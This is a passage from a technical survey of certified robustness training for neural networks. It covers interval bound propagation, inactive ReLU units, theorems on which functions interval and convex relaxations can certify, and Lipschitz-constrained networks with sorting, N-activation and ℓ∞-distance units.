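The penalty is the area of the triangle between ReLU and its upper bounding line for an unstable unit, and it is zero for both active and inactive units. It was applied only to training images on which the attack failed, since making an image easy to verify is pointless if the network isn't robust there. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the resulting networks averaged 78.19% clean accuracy and 61.97% certified accuracy, compared with 67.49% and 55.99% for the benchmark's IBP network. Good certified accuracy therefore doesn't require a loss that directly prefers inactive units to active ones.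 The penalty may still favour inactive units indirectly, through the interval widths in later layers.

If utilisation largely determined which images a network can handle, methods with different utilisation should fail on different images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified networks succeeded on each test image. On MNIST at radius 0.3, all six failed on 452 images, whereas independent failures would have produced almost no such images. TAPS, which had the highest certified accuracy at that radius, failed on 605 images, so all six networks shared about three-quarters of its failures. This suggests that most of the remaining errors come from difficult images or from a limit that all these methods share.

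At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that shared limit could be low utilisation itself. All six networks failed on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, about 81% of the MTL-IBP network's failures, and none of the certified methods activated more units at this radius. The results at this radius therefore can't separate any harm done by inactive units from the effects of over-regularisation. The case for useful sparsity is strongest on MNIST at 0.1, where the task is easy and TAPS outperforms IBP with fewer active units.

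### Whether certified networks are too small

Mao and colleagues found evidence in many settings that capacity is not the main limit on certified networks. With the hyperparameters from earlier papers, networks often overfitted, whereas networks short of capacity should struggle to fit even their training images. The researchers therefore strengthened the penalty on the absolute size of the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. On Tiny-ImageNet, this raised the certified accuracy of IBP from 19.04% to 19.82%, whereas it should have lowered accuracy if capacity were the main limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, even the weakest penalty they tested lowered IBP's certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%, so capacity is a more plausible limit there than in the other settings.

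Widening a network is another way to test whether inactive neurons reduce its capacity, because extra units could compensate for lost ones. Mao, Müller and colleagues found gains from width with IBP, and these carried over to the best certified training methods. This fits the capacity argument, but they also prove that squeezing a layer's values into fewer dimensions makes boxes imprecise, even if each box is as small as possible, so width may help by making the bounds tighter. De Palma and colleagues give a third explanation, that networks trained directly on bounds usually can't benefit from a tighter verifier and so need to be relatively large to perform at their best.

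Kaulen and colleagues compared five versions of the architecture on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, tuning each across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. The wide CNN-7 did very well across that range but wasn't always the best. For SABR, more than half of the best trade-offs came from CNN-7 at its standard width. One of the best trade-offs for MTL-IBP and one for CROWN-IBP came from the shallower CNN-5. A shorter limit on verification time may have favoured the smaller networks.

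Mao and colleagues' comparison on MNIST at 0.3 also shows only a moderate effect of size. With IBP, CNN-5 left 771 of 10,000 test images uncertified. The larger CNN-7 left 620, about a fifth fewer, but CNN-5 had also failed to certify 526 of those. Lyu and colleagues' small ramp network beat a much larger ReLU network on MNIST, which also suggests that the number of units is seldom the main constraint there.

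In pruning experiments with ordinary training, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues deleted units soon after they died and found no significant change in performance. However, their method also encourages units to die, which leaves fewer live ones. This reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that is difficult to classify, because the network needed many of the units that the method had pushed to die. A ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, classified 74.98% of test images correctly when trained without pruning, 71.52% with 62% of its units removed, and 66.34% with 74% removed.

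### Experiments that would settle the question

A similar test for certified networks would first count the units in each layer that are on for at least one training image. A new network with only that many units per layer could then be trained in the same way from new random weights. If it matched the original network, the units that died had made no difference to the original's performance. If it did worse, the extra units must have helped during training even though they later died, for example by providing more random starting weights to work from. If almost every unit were on for some image, the new network would be barely smaller than the original, and permanent death could not be a major cause of lost capacity.

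That result would still leave open whether too few units are active for each image. Batch normalisation offers a way to control this directly. A normalised unit's pre-activations have a mean of b, the learned shift, and a standard deviation of |a|, where a is the learned scale. If they are roughly normally distributed, the ratio b/|a| determines how often the unit is on:

| b/\|a\| | Share of inputs on which the unit is on |
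|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.84 | 20% |
| −1.28 | 10% |

Experimenters could control utilisation directly by holding this ratio fixed during training, without changing the loss or the architecture. If inactivity is harmful, certified accuracy should rise with utilisation, at least until utilisation reaches that of an ordinary network. If inactivity is only a symptom, accuracy should hardly change, and if sparsity is useful, accuracy should peak at low utilisation. More active units would also widen the intervals, so the experiment would need a complete verifier and a measure of tightness to distinguish a loss of robustness from looser bounds.

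## Which functions interval bounds can certify

Interval bounds could reduce a network's accuracy even if all its units were active. IBP certifies an image only if the intervals are tight enough, so training must find weights that both classify well and keep the intervals tight. ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. How much the need for tight intervals restricts them depends on which of these functions they can approximate with tight interval bounds, and which of those training finds. Several theorems address the first question, but much less is known about the second.

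### Two units that cancel

A network with one input x and two hidden units shows the problem. The units are h₁ = ReLU(x + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), and the output is h₁ − h₂. Whenever x is at least −1, both units are active, x cancels, and the output is exactly 1. IBP gives these bounds around x = 0:

| Radius ε | h₁ | h₂ | IBP bounds on h₁ − h₂ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [1.8, 2.2] | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.6, 1.4] | 1 |
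| 0.5 | [1.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 2] | 1 |
| 0.8 | [1.2, 2.8] | [0.2, 1.8] | [−0.6, 2.6] | 1 |

As in the two-pixel network, the lower bound combines values of h₁ and h₂ that no single input produces. If the output is a margin, IBP can't certify it at a radius of 0.5 or more, although no perturbation in the table changes the output. Activating more units wouldn't help, since both hidden units are already active. IBP could certify a different network, such as one with no hidden units and an output bias of 1.

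Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give a less trivial pair of ReLU networks. Both compute exactly the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. On the interval [0, 1], IBP bounds the output of one network by [0, 1.5] and the other by [0, 1]. The looseness therefore comes from the network rather than the function, which raises the question of whether every function has a network with tight bounds.

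### Nearly exact bounds for any continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove that the answer is yes, up to an error as small as one likes. Let f be a continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let δ be any positive number. Then some ReLU network has the following property for every box in the region, where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on the box:

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP interval ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

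A trained network is a continuous function, so the theorem applies to it. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, for example, IBP certified the MTL-IBP network on almost none of the CIFAR-10 images that a complete verifier certified at 2/255. With δ set below the smallest worst-case margin among those images, the theorem implies that another ReLU network makes the same predictions on them and that IBP alone could certify it on all of them. Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

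Their proof builds the network in five steps:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices, each at most δ/2 high.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 within one grid step.
3. For each slice, find the grid boxes on which f lies above the slice. Give each of them a local bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid point.
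4. Add up the bumps for each slice, clip the sum at 1 and multiply it by the height of the slice.
5. Add up the slices and the minimum of f.

Step 3 includes grid boxes made of many cells because bumps that each covered a single cell would give loose bounds. A perturbation box spanning two cells would give both bumps the interval [0, 1], so their sum would have a lower bound of 0 even if f were high on the whole box. A bump that covers both cells outputs exactly 1 there, and the clipping in step 4 removes whatever the other bumps add. For any box, at most two slices make the lower bound imprecise and at most two make the upper bound imprecise, so each bound is off by at most δ.

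Each bump takes the minimum of several clipped inputs, using this formula for two inputs a and b:

min(a, b) = ½ · (ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a))

The formula has the cancellation problem. If a and b both range over [0, 1], IBP gives [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. But inside the bump's box, clipping sets both inputs to exactly 1, so their intervals have zero width and IBP's bounds are exact. The clipping function is 1 − ReLU(1 − z), and its ReLU unit is inactive there, so the tight bounds in this construction come from inactive units.

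The construction needs an enormous network. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels, one bump needs 1,568 clipped inputs and 1,567 minima of four ReLU units each, or nearly 8,000 units in total. The number of bumps adds far more to the network's size. Even a grid with only two steps per pixel has three possible intervals for each pixel, and so 3⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 375 digits. A slice needs a bump for every box on which f is high enough.

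### Other activation functions and the difficulty of the search

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to "squashable" activation functions. A function t is squashable if it never decreases and approaches different finite limits on the left and right, or if copies of it can be combined into such a function. Sigmoid and tanh meet the first condition. ReLU and two smoother relatives, softplus and ELU, meet the second through the combination t(1 − t(−x)), which for ReLU is a ramp from 0 to 1.

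Such a function becomes close to a step when its input is multiplied by a large number. The difference between two shifted steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 outside it. Adding these differences over all the input dimensions and applying one more step gives a local bump. With ReLU, this construction takes about 3,100 units per bump for an MNIST image instead of nearly 8,000, but the number of bumps is still exponential.

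Wang and colleagues also show that an efficient general construction is unlikely to exist. If an algorithm could quickly turn any network into a nearly equivalent one with tight interval bounds, a single IBP pass through the new network would give the approximate range of the original. For networks with outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that finding this range with an error below 1/2 is harder than any NP-complete problem, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Making a network provable by IBP is therefore hard in the worst case, even if the network is already robust, though this doesn't predict how well gradient descent will do on photographs.

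### Where exact bounds are impossible

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit that needs only three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, and a positive output means the class of 0. The function 1 − |x| classifies all three robustly at every radius below 1. As a ReLU network it is

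1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Around 0, IBP bounds each ReLU term by [0, ε] and so gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε on the output, although the two terms can't both be positive. It certifies the point 0 only at radii below 1/2. A network designed for a particular radius α does better:

1 − k · ReLU(x − α) − k · ReLU(−x − α), with k = 1/(1 − α)

For α = 0.9, k is 10. Both units are inactive on the whole box around 0, so the output there is exactly 1. Around the point 2, the output interval is [−19, −1]. IBP therefore certifies all three points at a radius of 0.9. As α approaches 1, k grows without limit. Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove that no ReLU network lets IBP certify these three points at every radius below 1.

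The theorem's limit is narrow, because a suitable network exists for each single radius below 1. It matters only when the boxes around different classes almost touch, and the benchmarks test one fixed radius at a time.

A second theorem gives a much stricter limit for networks with one hidden layer. It considers a row of points spaced 2 apart, with alternating classes, where the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each point. With ReLU, IBP can't certify such a network at radius α if the row has at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, where ⌈2/α⌉ is 2/α rounded up. This is 9 points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1. Once a ReLU unit switches on, its output keeps growing, so other units must cancel its slope, but IBP adds up the slopes instead of cancelling them. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust for any number of points, but IBP can't prove it once the row reaches this length.

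Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which piecewise linear functions have a ReLU network with exactly correct bounds on every box. Besides IBP and CROWN, they study the triangle relaxation, which keeps both lower lines for an unstable unit, 0 and z, where CROWN chooses one. For functions of one input, their results and earlier ones are:

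| Bounding method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN with a fixed choice of lower line | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Joint bounds on all units in a layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The convex function |x| is an example that defeats IBP. With two inputs, even the triangle fails, and the counterexample is as simple as the larger of two numbers:

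max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

The function max(x, y) can be written as the ReLU network y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both range over [0, 1], the true range of the output is [0, 1], but interval bound propagation (IBP) gives [0, 2] and the triangle relaxation gives [0, 1.5]. Adding units or layers doesn't help, because any finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has a point on the line x = y near which every unit is always on, always off, or switches exactly on that line. Close to that point, the triangle bounds are no better than those for y + ReLU(x − y).

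None of these results on exact bounds can explain by itself why certified networks lose accuracy, because certification requires only a positive lower bound on the margin, and the approximation theorem allows the error to be as small as necessary. Mirman and colleagues also report some evidence against a large practical effect. The limits they prove don't apply to activation functions that both rise and fall, such as the absolute value, which lets IBP certify 1 − |x| at every radius below 1. But in their preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with such functions made neither training nor certification easier.

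The limits also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding breaks the formula for the minimum, which then returns 0 when given 1 and a sufficiently small positive number. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore proves a new theorem for floating-point networks with inputs between −1 and 1. For any target function, rounded to floating-point values, some network has exactly correct interval bounds on every box. The three-point argument fails here because a function on finitely many inputs can jump from negative to positive without passing through zero.

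### What this means for the choice of activation function

The floating-point theorem is little help in choosing an activation function. It covers ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but also the identity, which no one would choose for a classifier. The theorem holds for the identity, even though that function leaves its input unchanged, because rounding errors supply the necessary nonlinearity.

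The theorems for real numbers are more informative about ParamRamp, the leaky ReLU that flattens again above a learned point r. If its slope is zero outside the ramp, its limits are 0 and r, so it is squashable for any positive r. Setting every r to the same value gives the kind of network Wang and colleagues consider, so their existence theorem applies. The three-point limit also applies, because two ReLU units in successive layers reproduce such a ramp with identical interval bounds, and anything impossible for ReLU networks of every depth is therefore impossible for these ramp networks too.

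The limit on single-layer networks, by contrast, does not hold for every monotone bounded activation function. Mirman and colleagues write that their theorems extend to all such functions, but a ramp with slope zero outside its rising section is a counterexample. Suppose the points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with α = 0.5. The first ramp unit rises from 0 to 1 between 2.5 and 3.5, the second between 4.5 and 5.5, and so on, so every box lies in a flat region of every unit. With outgoing weights that alternate between 2 and −2 and an output bias of −1, IBP gives exactly −1, 1, −1 and so on. Eight ramp units can therefore certify nine points, which no single layer of ReLU units can do, however wide.

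This gives ramps an advantage in shallow networks, which is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the zero-slope ramp improved most over ReLU in their smallest MNIST network. In deeper networks, pairs of ReLU layers can do the same thing. Baader, Müller and colleagues build monotone functions from such pairs.

A slope of 0.01 outside the ramp weakens the advantage. In the same construction, each unit would add 0.01 to the radius of the output interval, so about 100 units would use up the margin of 1. A ramp with this slope has no finite limits, so it isn't itself squashable. Subtracting 0.01z from its output restores the limits, but IBP bounds the two terms separately, so the proof by Wang and colleagues doesn't carry over without further work. The ramp with slope 0.01 does meet the sufficient conditions given by Hwang and colleagues if r is at least 1/2, as does the ramp with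 slope zero. These theorems all treat r as fixed, and none shows that learning r makes a good network easier to find.

### Bounding several units together

Joint bounds address cancellation directly because they capture how units vary together. In the network y + ReLU(x − y), with x and y in [0, 1], a joint bound on y and the unit's output gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on the network's output, compared with 1.5 for the triangle relaxation.

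Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that bounds that constrain several neurons jointly, like interval bounds, aren't always exact. In their example, the values (u₁, u₂) of two hidden units can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never the midpoint (1, 1). Linear constraints on one layer at a time that allow both points must also allow the midpoint. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The minimum over the values the units can actually take is 1, but the result at the midpoint is 0, so the verifier can't prove a lower bound above 0.

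The error can be arbitrarily large in other networks. Bounding several layers together removes the problem only if the method covers the network's full depth. For any smaller fixed fraction of the depth, the method fails on some networks. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh, so switching to either doesn't avoid the problem.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev also show that any ReLU network can be rewritten so that joint bounds on each layer are exact for a given set of inputs. They contrast this with the impossibility result for the triangle, but that result demands exact bounds on every box. For one fixed box, even IBP can be exact after rewriting. If x and y range over [0, 1], the network

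1 − ReLU(1 − (y + ReLU(x − y)))

still computes max(x, y), and IBP bounds it by exactly [0, 1]. Such rewriting is of little practical use, because it requires knowing the true range in advance. The clearer advantage of joint bounds is that they are exact for the original network y + ReLU(x − y) on every box, which no ReLU network for this function achieves with the triangle.

Joint bounds could also speed up complete verifiers, which split unstable units into cases. With bounds on single units, the verifier that Mao, Zhang and Vechev analyse must keep splitting until every unit is stable. With the tightest joint bounds on each layer, it can sometimes stop earlier, and in one example the number of cases is exponentially smaller, but each case takes much more computation. As a compromise, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint bounds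 only for a small subset of units, chosen by a heuristic, and bounding the rest one at a time.

Training with joint bounds has so far only been proposed. Baader, Müller and colleagues give one reason to expect tighter bounds in general to help. For a convex function of one input with ten bends, the triangle gives exact bounds for 1,024 different single-layer networks, while CROWN with its lower line fixed at zero does so for only one network of the corresponding form. They suggest that tighter bounds would make more good networks available to training, provided the optimisation problems these bounds cause can be overcome. Certified training has so far concentrated on bounds for single units, so it is unknown whether training with joint bounds would leave more units active.

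## Activation functions in networks certified without interval training

Another way to certify a network is to limit how fast its output can change with its input. A large enough margin on the unperturbed image then proves robustness, without bounds on individual units. ReLU suits this approach badly too, but here the problem is that the limit pushes units to stay on, whereas interval training pushes them to switch off.

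### Certifying from the margin

A network f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y

Most of this research measures distance with the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. A perturbation of length ε moves the vector of logits by at most ε and changes the gap between two logits by at most √2 · ε. The network is therefore robust at every radius below the margin divided by √2. At 36/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, a margin above 0.20 is enough. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, point out that this certificate takes only one forward pass.

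Designers guarantee the property by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, since a network's output can change no faster than the product of its layers' limits. A weight matrix's limit is its 2-norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The product can be far above the network's true limit, so the design has to keep the two close. Orthogonal matrices leave the length of every vector unchanged, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider them fundamental to building such networks.

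Certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm isn't comparable with the figures for boxes in earlier sections. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers a change of at most 0.65/255 in each, far less than the 8/255 of the box benchmark.

### How ReLU loses slope

The function |x| shows what ReLU costs. A network with one hidden layer can compute it as

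|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Two ReLU neurons can compute |x| with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1. Each pair of weights has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, even though |x| never changes faster than x. Scaling both norms down to 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which halves every margin and therefore every certified radius.

No choice of weights makes the product of the two norms less than 2. Let unit i have incoming weight w_i and outgoing weight v_i. When x is large and positive, only units with a positive w_i are on, and their products v_i w_i must add up to 1. When x is large and negative, the units with a negative w_i are on, and their products must add up to −1. The absolute values of all the products therefore add up to at least 2, and the product of the two norms is at least that sum.

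More layers don't help either. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that a network is linear if it meets three conditions:

- Every weight matrix has a 2-norm of at most 1.
- The activation function acts on each unit separately, never decreases and never has a slope above 1.
- The network has one output, whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

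The proof traces the gradient backwards through the network. No layer can increase the gradient's norm, so every layer must preserve it. In the last hidden layer, this requires every unit with a nonzero outgoing weight to have slope 1 almost everywhere. That layer is then linear and can be merged with the output layer. Repeating the argument for each earlier layer shows that the whole network is linear. The theorem covers ReLU, ordinary leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and also ParamRamp, which meets the same conditions.

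A classifier doesn't need to meet the third condition, a slope of 1 everywhere, so the theorem doesn't imply that a 1-Lipschitz ReLU classifier must be linear. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with and without a Lipschitz limit. Without one, almost no unit was on for more than 40% of the training images. Tighter limits kept units on more often, and in the worst case about 10% were on for every image. Anil and colleagues call these units "undead" because they add no nonlinearity. Permanently dead units add none either, but undead units still pass on information. Even with units on more often, a ReLU network with a Lipschitz limit of 10 reached a slope of only about 8.

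ReLU works much better in a layer with a skip connection. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, describe one such design, the convex potential layer:

f(x) = x − (2/‖P‖²) · Pᵀ ReLU(Px + b)

With a single input, P = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 · ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The layer passes x through unchanged when the unit is off and reverses its sign when the unit is on. The slope is therefore 1 or −1, so the gradient keeps its size even when the unit is off. The theorem doesn't apply, because the skip connection carries the signal past the activation function.

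### Units that sort

Anil and colleagues' own solution is to replace ReLU with sorting. Their GroupSort function divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin and returns the larger value and then the smaller. For x = −0.6, a MaxMin network computes |x| in three steps:

1. Multiply x by 1/√2 and −1/√2, which gives −0.424 and 0.424.
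2. Sort the pair into 0.424 and −0.424.
3. Multiply by 1/√2 and −1/√2 again and add the results, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Both sets of weights have norm 1. Sorting only rearranges values, so the gradient keeps its length whatever the input.

Anil and colleagues also prove that MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. This theorem uses a different weight limit. After the first layer, the absolute values of the weights into each unit must sum to at most 1, and the first layer's limit depends on the input norm. The proof places any two such networks side by side and sorts their outputs, which gives the maximum and minimum of their two functions. This step fails under a 2-norm limit, because stacking two matrices of norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm √2. They left that case open, though 2-norm limits are the natural choice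 for ℓ2 certificates.

In one experiment, they trained networks of different depths to represent a cone with slope 1 in many dimensions. A perfect network would score 1.00:

| Activation function | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

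This task is a worst case for ReLU because it requires a slope of 1 everywhere, which the theorem rules out. Results on it are weak evidence of how much accuracy an image classifier would lose by using ReLU.

### Later activation functions

MaxMin swaps two values if they are in the wrong order, which amounts to reflecting the point (z₁, z₂) across the line z₁ = z₂. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) introduces Householder activations, which allow the line to have any angle. For an angle parameter θ, the unit keeps the pair if z₁ sin(θ/2) > z₂ cos(θ/2) and otherwise replaces it with

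(z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ, z₁ sin θ − z₂ cos θ)

The Householder activation becomes MaxMin when its angle θ is 90°. Making the angle adjustable may help training, but it doesn't let the network represent any function that MaxMin can't. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) proves that, on a closed and bounded region, 1-Lipschitz networks with Householder, GroupSort or absolute-value activations all represent the same functions, and that ReLU networks represent only some of them. Networks using leaky ReLU with a learned slope can represent them all, because a slope of −1 turns the activation into |x|.

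Prach and Lampert found a simple function that none of these networks can represent. It has slope 1 up to −1/2, slope −1 from there to 1/2, and slope 1 afterwards, like a slanted letter N. Between −x and x it rises by 2x − 2, so its average slope is 1 − 1/x, which approaches 1 as x grows. They use this property to show that networks built from absolute values can't compute the function. The proof covers exact representation on the whole line, but they report that MaxMin networks also seem unable to approximate the function between −3 and 3. This suggests that the answer to the question Anil and colleagues left open is no.

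The N-activation makes this shape available in a single unit, with two learned bends θ₁ ≤ θ₂:

N(x) = x − 2θ₁ if x ≤ θ₁

N(x) = −x if θ₁ ≤ x ≤ θ₂

N(x) = x − 2θ₂ if x ≥ θ₂

An N-activation with both bends at zero leaves its input unchanged. With the upper bend θ₂ at zero and the lower bend θ₁ far below every input, it computes |x|. Networks with N-activations can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one input that consists of finitely many straight pieces. The proof uses k + 5 linear layers of width two for a function with k bends, and it doesn't extend to several inputs. In certified classification, Prach and Lampert describe the N-activation only as competitive with MaxMin.

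Learned spline activations are even more flexible. Each consists of connected straight pieces whose slopes can be adjusted during training within the 1-Lipschitz limit, and three pieces are enough to represent the same functions of one input. However, Prach and Lampert note that earlier work needed three learning rates and additional loss terms to train such networks. The N-activation avoids some of this difficulty by fixing the slopes and learning only where the bends occur.

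### How much the choice matters in 2026

MaxMin became a common choice in this field. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) credits MaxMin networks with the best verified accuracy in five papers from 2021 to 2023. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues replaced it with a simpler function, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the units and leaves the others unchanged. At β = 0.5 it equals MaxMin apart from a rotation before and after, which orthogonal weight matrices can absorb. They compared the functions in the same network of 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 (figures in per cent):

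| Activation function | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4 | 72.7 | 42.6 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 42.9 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 42.3 |

The results at 36/255 span only 0.7 points. MaxMin and β-Abs with β = 0.5 can represent the same functions, so the 0.2-point difference between them may be due to variation in training. The other differences are not much larger.

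Architecture and scale have mattered far more than the choice of activation function. Hu and colleagues list certified accuracies at a radius of 36/255 of 61.4% for a network from 2021, 70.6% for one from 2025, and 73.2% for their own. Their network reached 81.7% with 512 million parameters and additional generated training images. On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters reached 41.2% at the same radius. ReLU remained usable with skip connections. A large network of convex potential layers, a design that usually uses ReLU, was certified on 64.4% of CIFAR-10 images, about the same as an orthogonal network from the same year (64.3%), but it had 236 million parameters and the orthogonal network had 18 million.

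Lack of capacity is a more plausible problem in these networks than in interval-trained ones, which Mao and colleagues often found to overfit. Prach and Lampert observe that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it, and Hu and colleagues note that earlier networks often underfitted even on CIFAR-100. The problem is easing, since the larger networks that Hu and colleagues trained began to overfit on small datasets, so they added generated images.

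### Units that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum and the activation function together. Each unit measures how far its input vector is from a learned vector w, using only the largest difference in any coordinate:

u(x) = max_j |x_j − w_j| + b

If every coordinate of x changes by at most ε, each difference also changes by at most ε, and so does their maximum. The unit is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and so is any network of such units. Each logit can change by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the box.

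For the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.3) and w = (0.1, 0.9), the absolute differences are 0.4 and 0.6, so with b = 0 the unit outputs 0.6. On the box with ε = 0.2, its output runs from 0.4 to 0.8. This interval is as wide as each pixel's interval, whereas a weighted sum adds up the widths of all its inputs.

Each unit in what Zhang, Cai and colleagues call an ℓ∞-distance net computes the largest difference between a coordinate of its input and the matching coordinate of its weight vector w. These units can't become inactive, because an attacker can always raise the output by ε by moving the coordinate with the largest difference further from w, so the output is never constant over a box. But only the weight with the largest difference receives a gradient, and in the first attempts at training fewer than 1% of the parameters changed during an epoch. A unit whose output varies can also go unused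 if other inputs to the next layer always produce larger differences. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore began training with a smoother distance, which gives every coordinate some gradient, and gradually sharpened it into the maximum.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network had a verified error of 66.70%. Adding a small conventional network on top, trained with IBP, lowered it to 64.58%. Shi and colleagues list 64.90%, perhaps from an earlier version of the paper. Both figures are close to those of the best ramp and ReLU networks of 2021, which were about 65%. When Shi and colleagues shortened training from 800 epochs to 160, the error rose to 68.44%. In 2025, the best tuned ReLU network of Mao and colleagues had almost exactly the same certified accuracy as the 2021 combination, but its clean accuracy was about 3.5 points higher.

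MaxMin networks do far worse against box perturbations. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Zhang, Cai and colleagues report certified accuracies of 2.0% for GroupSort and 92.64% for their own network, though the GroupSort network was much smaller. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) offers a possible explanation. In the ℓ∞ setting, MaxMin networks can't approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions unless their depth grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. A distance unit compares all its inputs at once, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues prove that networks of these units can approximate every such function with a width two more than the number of inputs.

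Distance units can represent the training data, so the obstacle lies elsewhere. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs a two-layer network with one hidden unit for each training image. Each unit computes the distance from the input to its image, and the output layer picks the class of the nearest image. If images of different classes are far enough apart, the network is certifiably robust on the entire training set, but the construction guarantees nothing about new images.

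### What carries over to interval training

Sorting units would remove the cause of inactivity under IBP, because they have no flat region. But they would also remove an easy way to narrow the intervals. If the inputs of a MaxMin pair have the intervals [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂], the outputs have the intervals

[max(l₁, l₂), max(u₁, u₂)] and [min(l₁, l₂), min(u₁, u₂)]

Taking the maximum and minimum of two intervals preserves their total width. For example, the inputs [0, 1] and [0.4, 0.6] give a maximum of [0.4, 1] and a minimum of [0, 0.6], and each pair has a total width of 1.2.

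ReLU halves the average interval width at initialisation, so replacing it with MaxMin would double the growth factor per layer. Based on Shi and colleagues' calculation for CNN-7, total growth up to the last hidden layer would rise from a factor of about 300,000 to about 10 million. Halving the standard deviation of their initial weights would correct this at the start of training. After that, training could narrow the intervals only by changing the weights, for example by shrinking a unit's outgoing weights to zero. The unit would then have no effect on the output, but measures of utilisation would still count it as active.

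Absolute-value units behave differently under IBP, even though they are equivalent to MaxMin under a 2-norm limit. The table compares three ways of computing |x|:

| Interval of x | True range | Two ReLU units | MaxMin pair | Absolute-value unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| [−0.1, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.4] | [−0.1, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] |
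| [−0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.4] | [−0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |

The absolute-value unit has the narrowest output when its input interval is centred on zero. Interval training would therefore push it towards the bend rather than into a flat region. This would keep the unit in use but make it unstable, the hardest state for complete verifiers. Mirman and colleagues' preliminary experiments with such functions were disappointing, which is a further reason for caution.

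A network built from the orthogonal matrices that make ℓ2 certificates tight would be almost impossible to certify with IBP. In a random orthogonal matrix with 1,024 inputs and outputs, the absolute values in each row add up to about 25, so each layer would make the average interval about 25 times wider.

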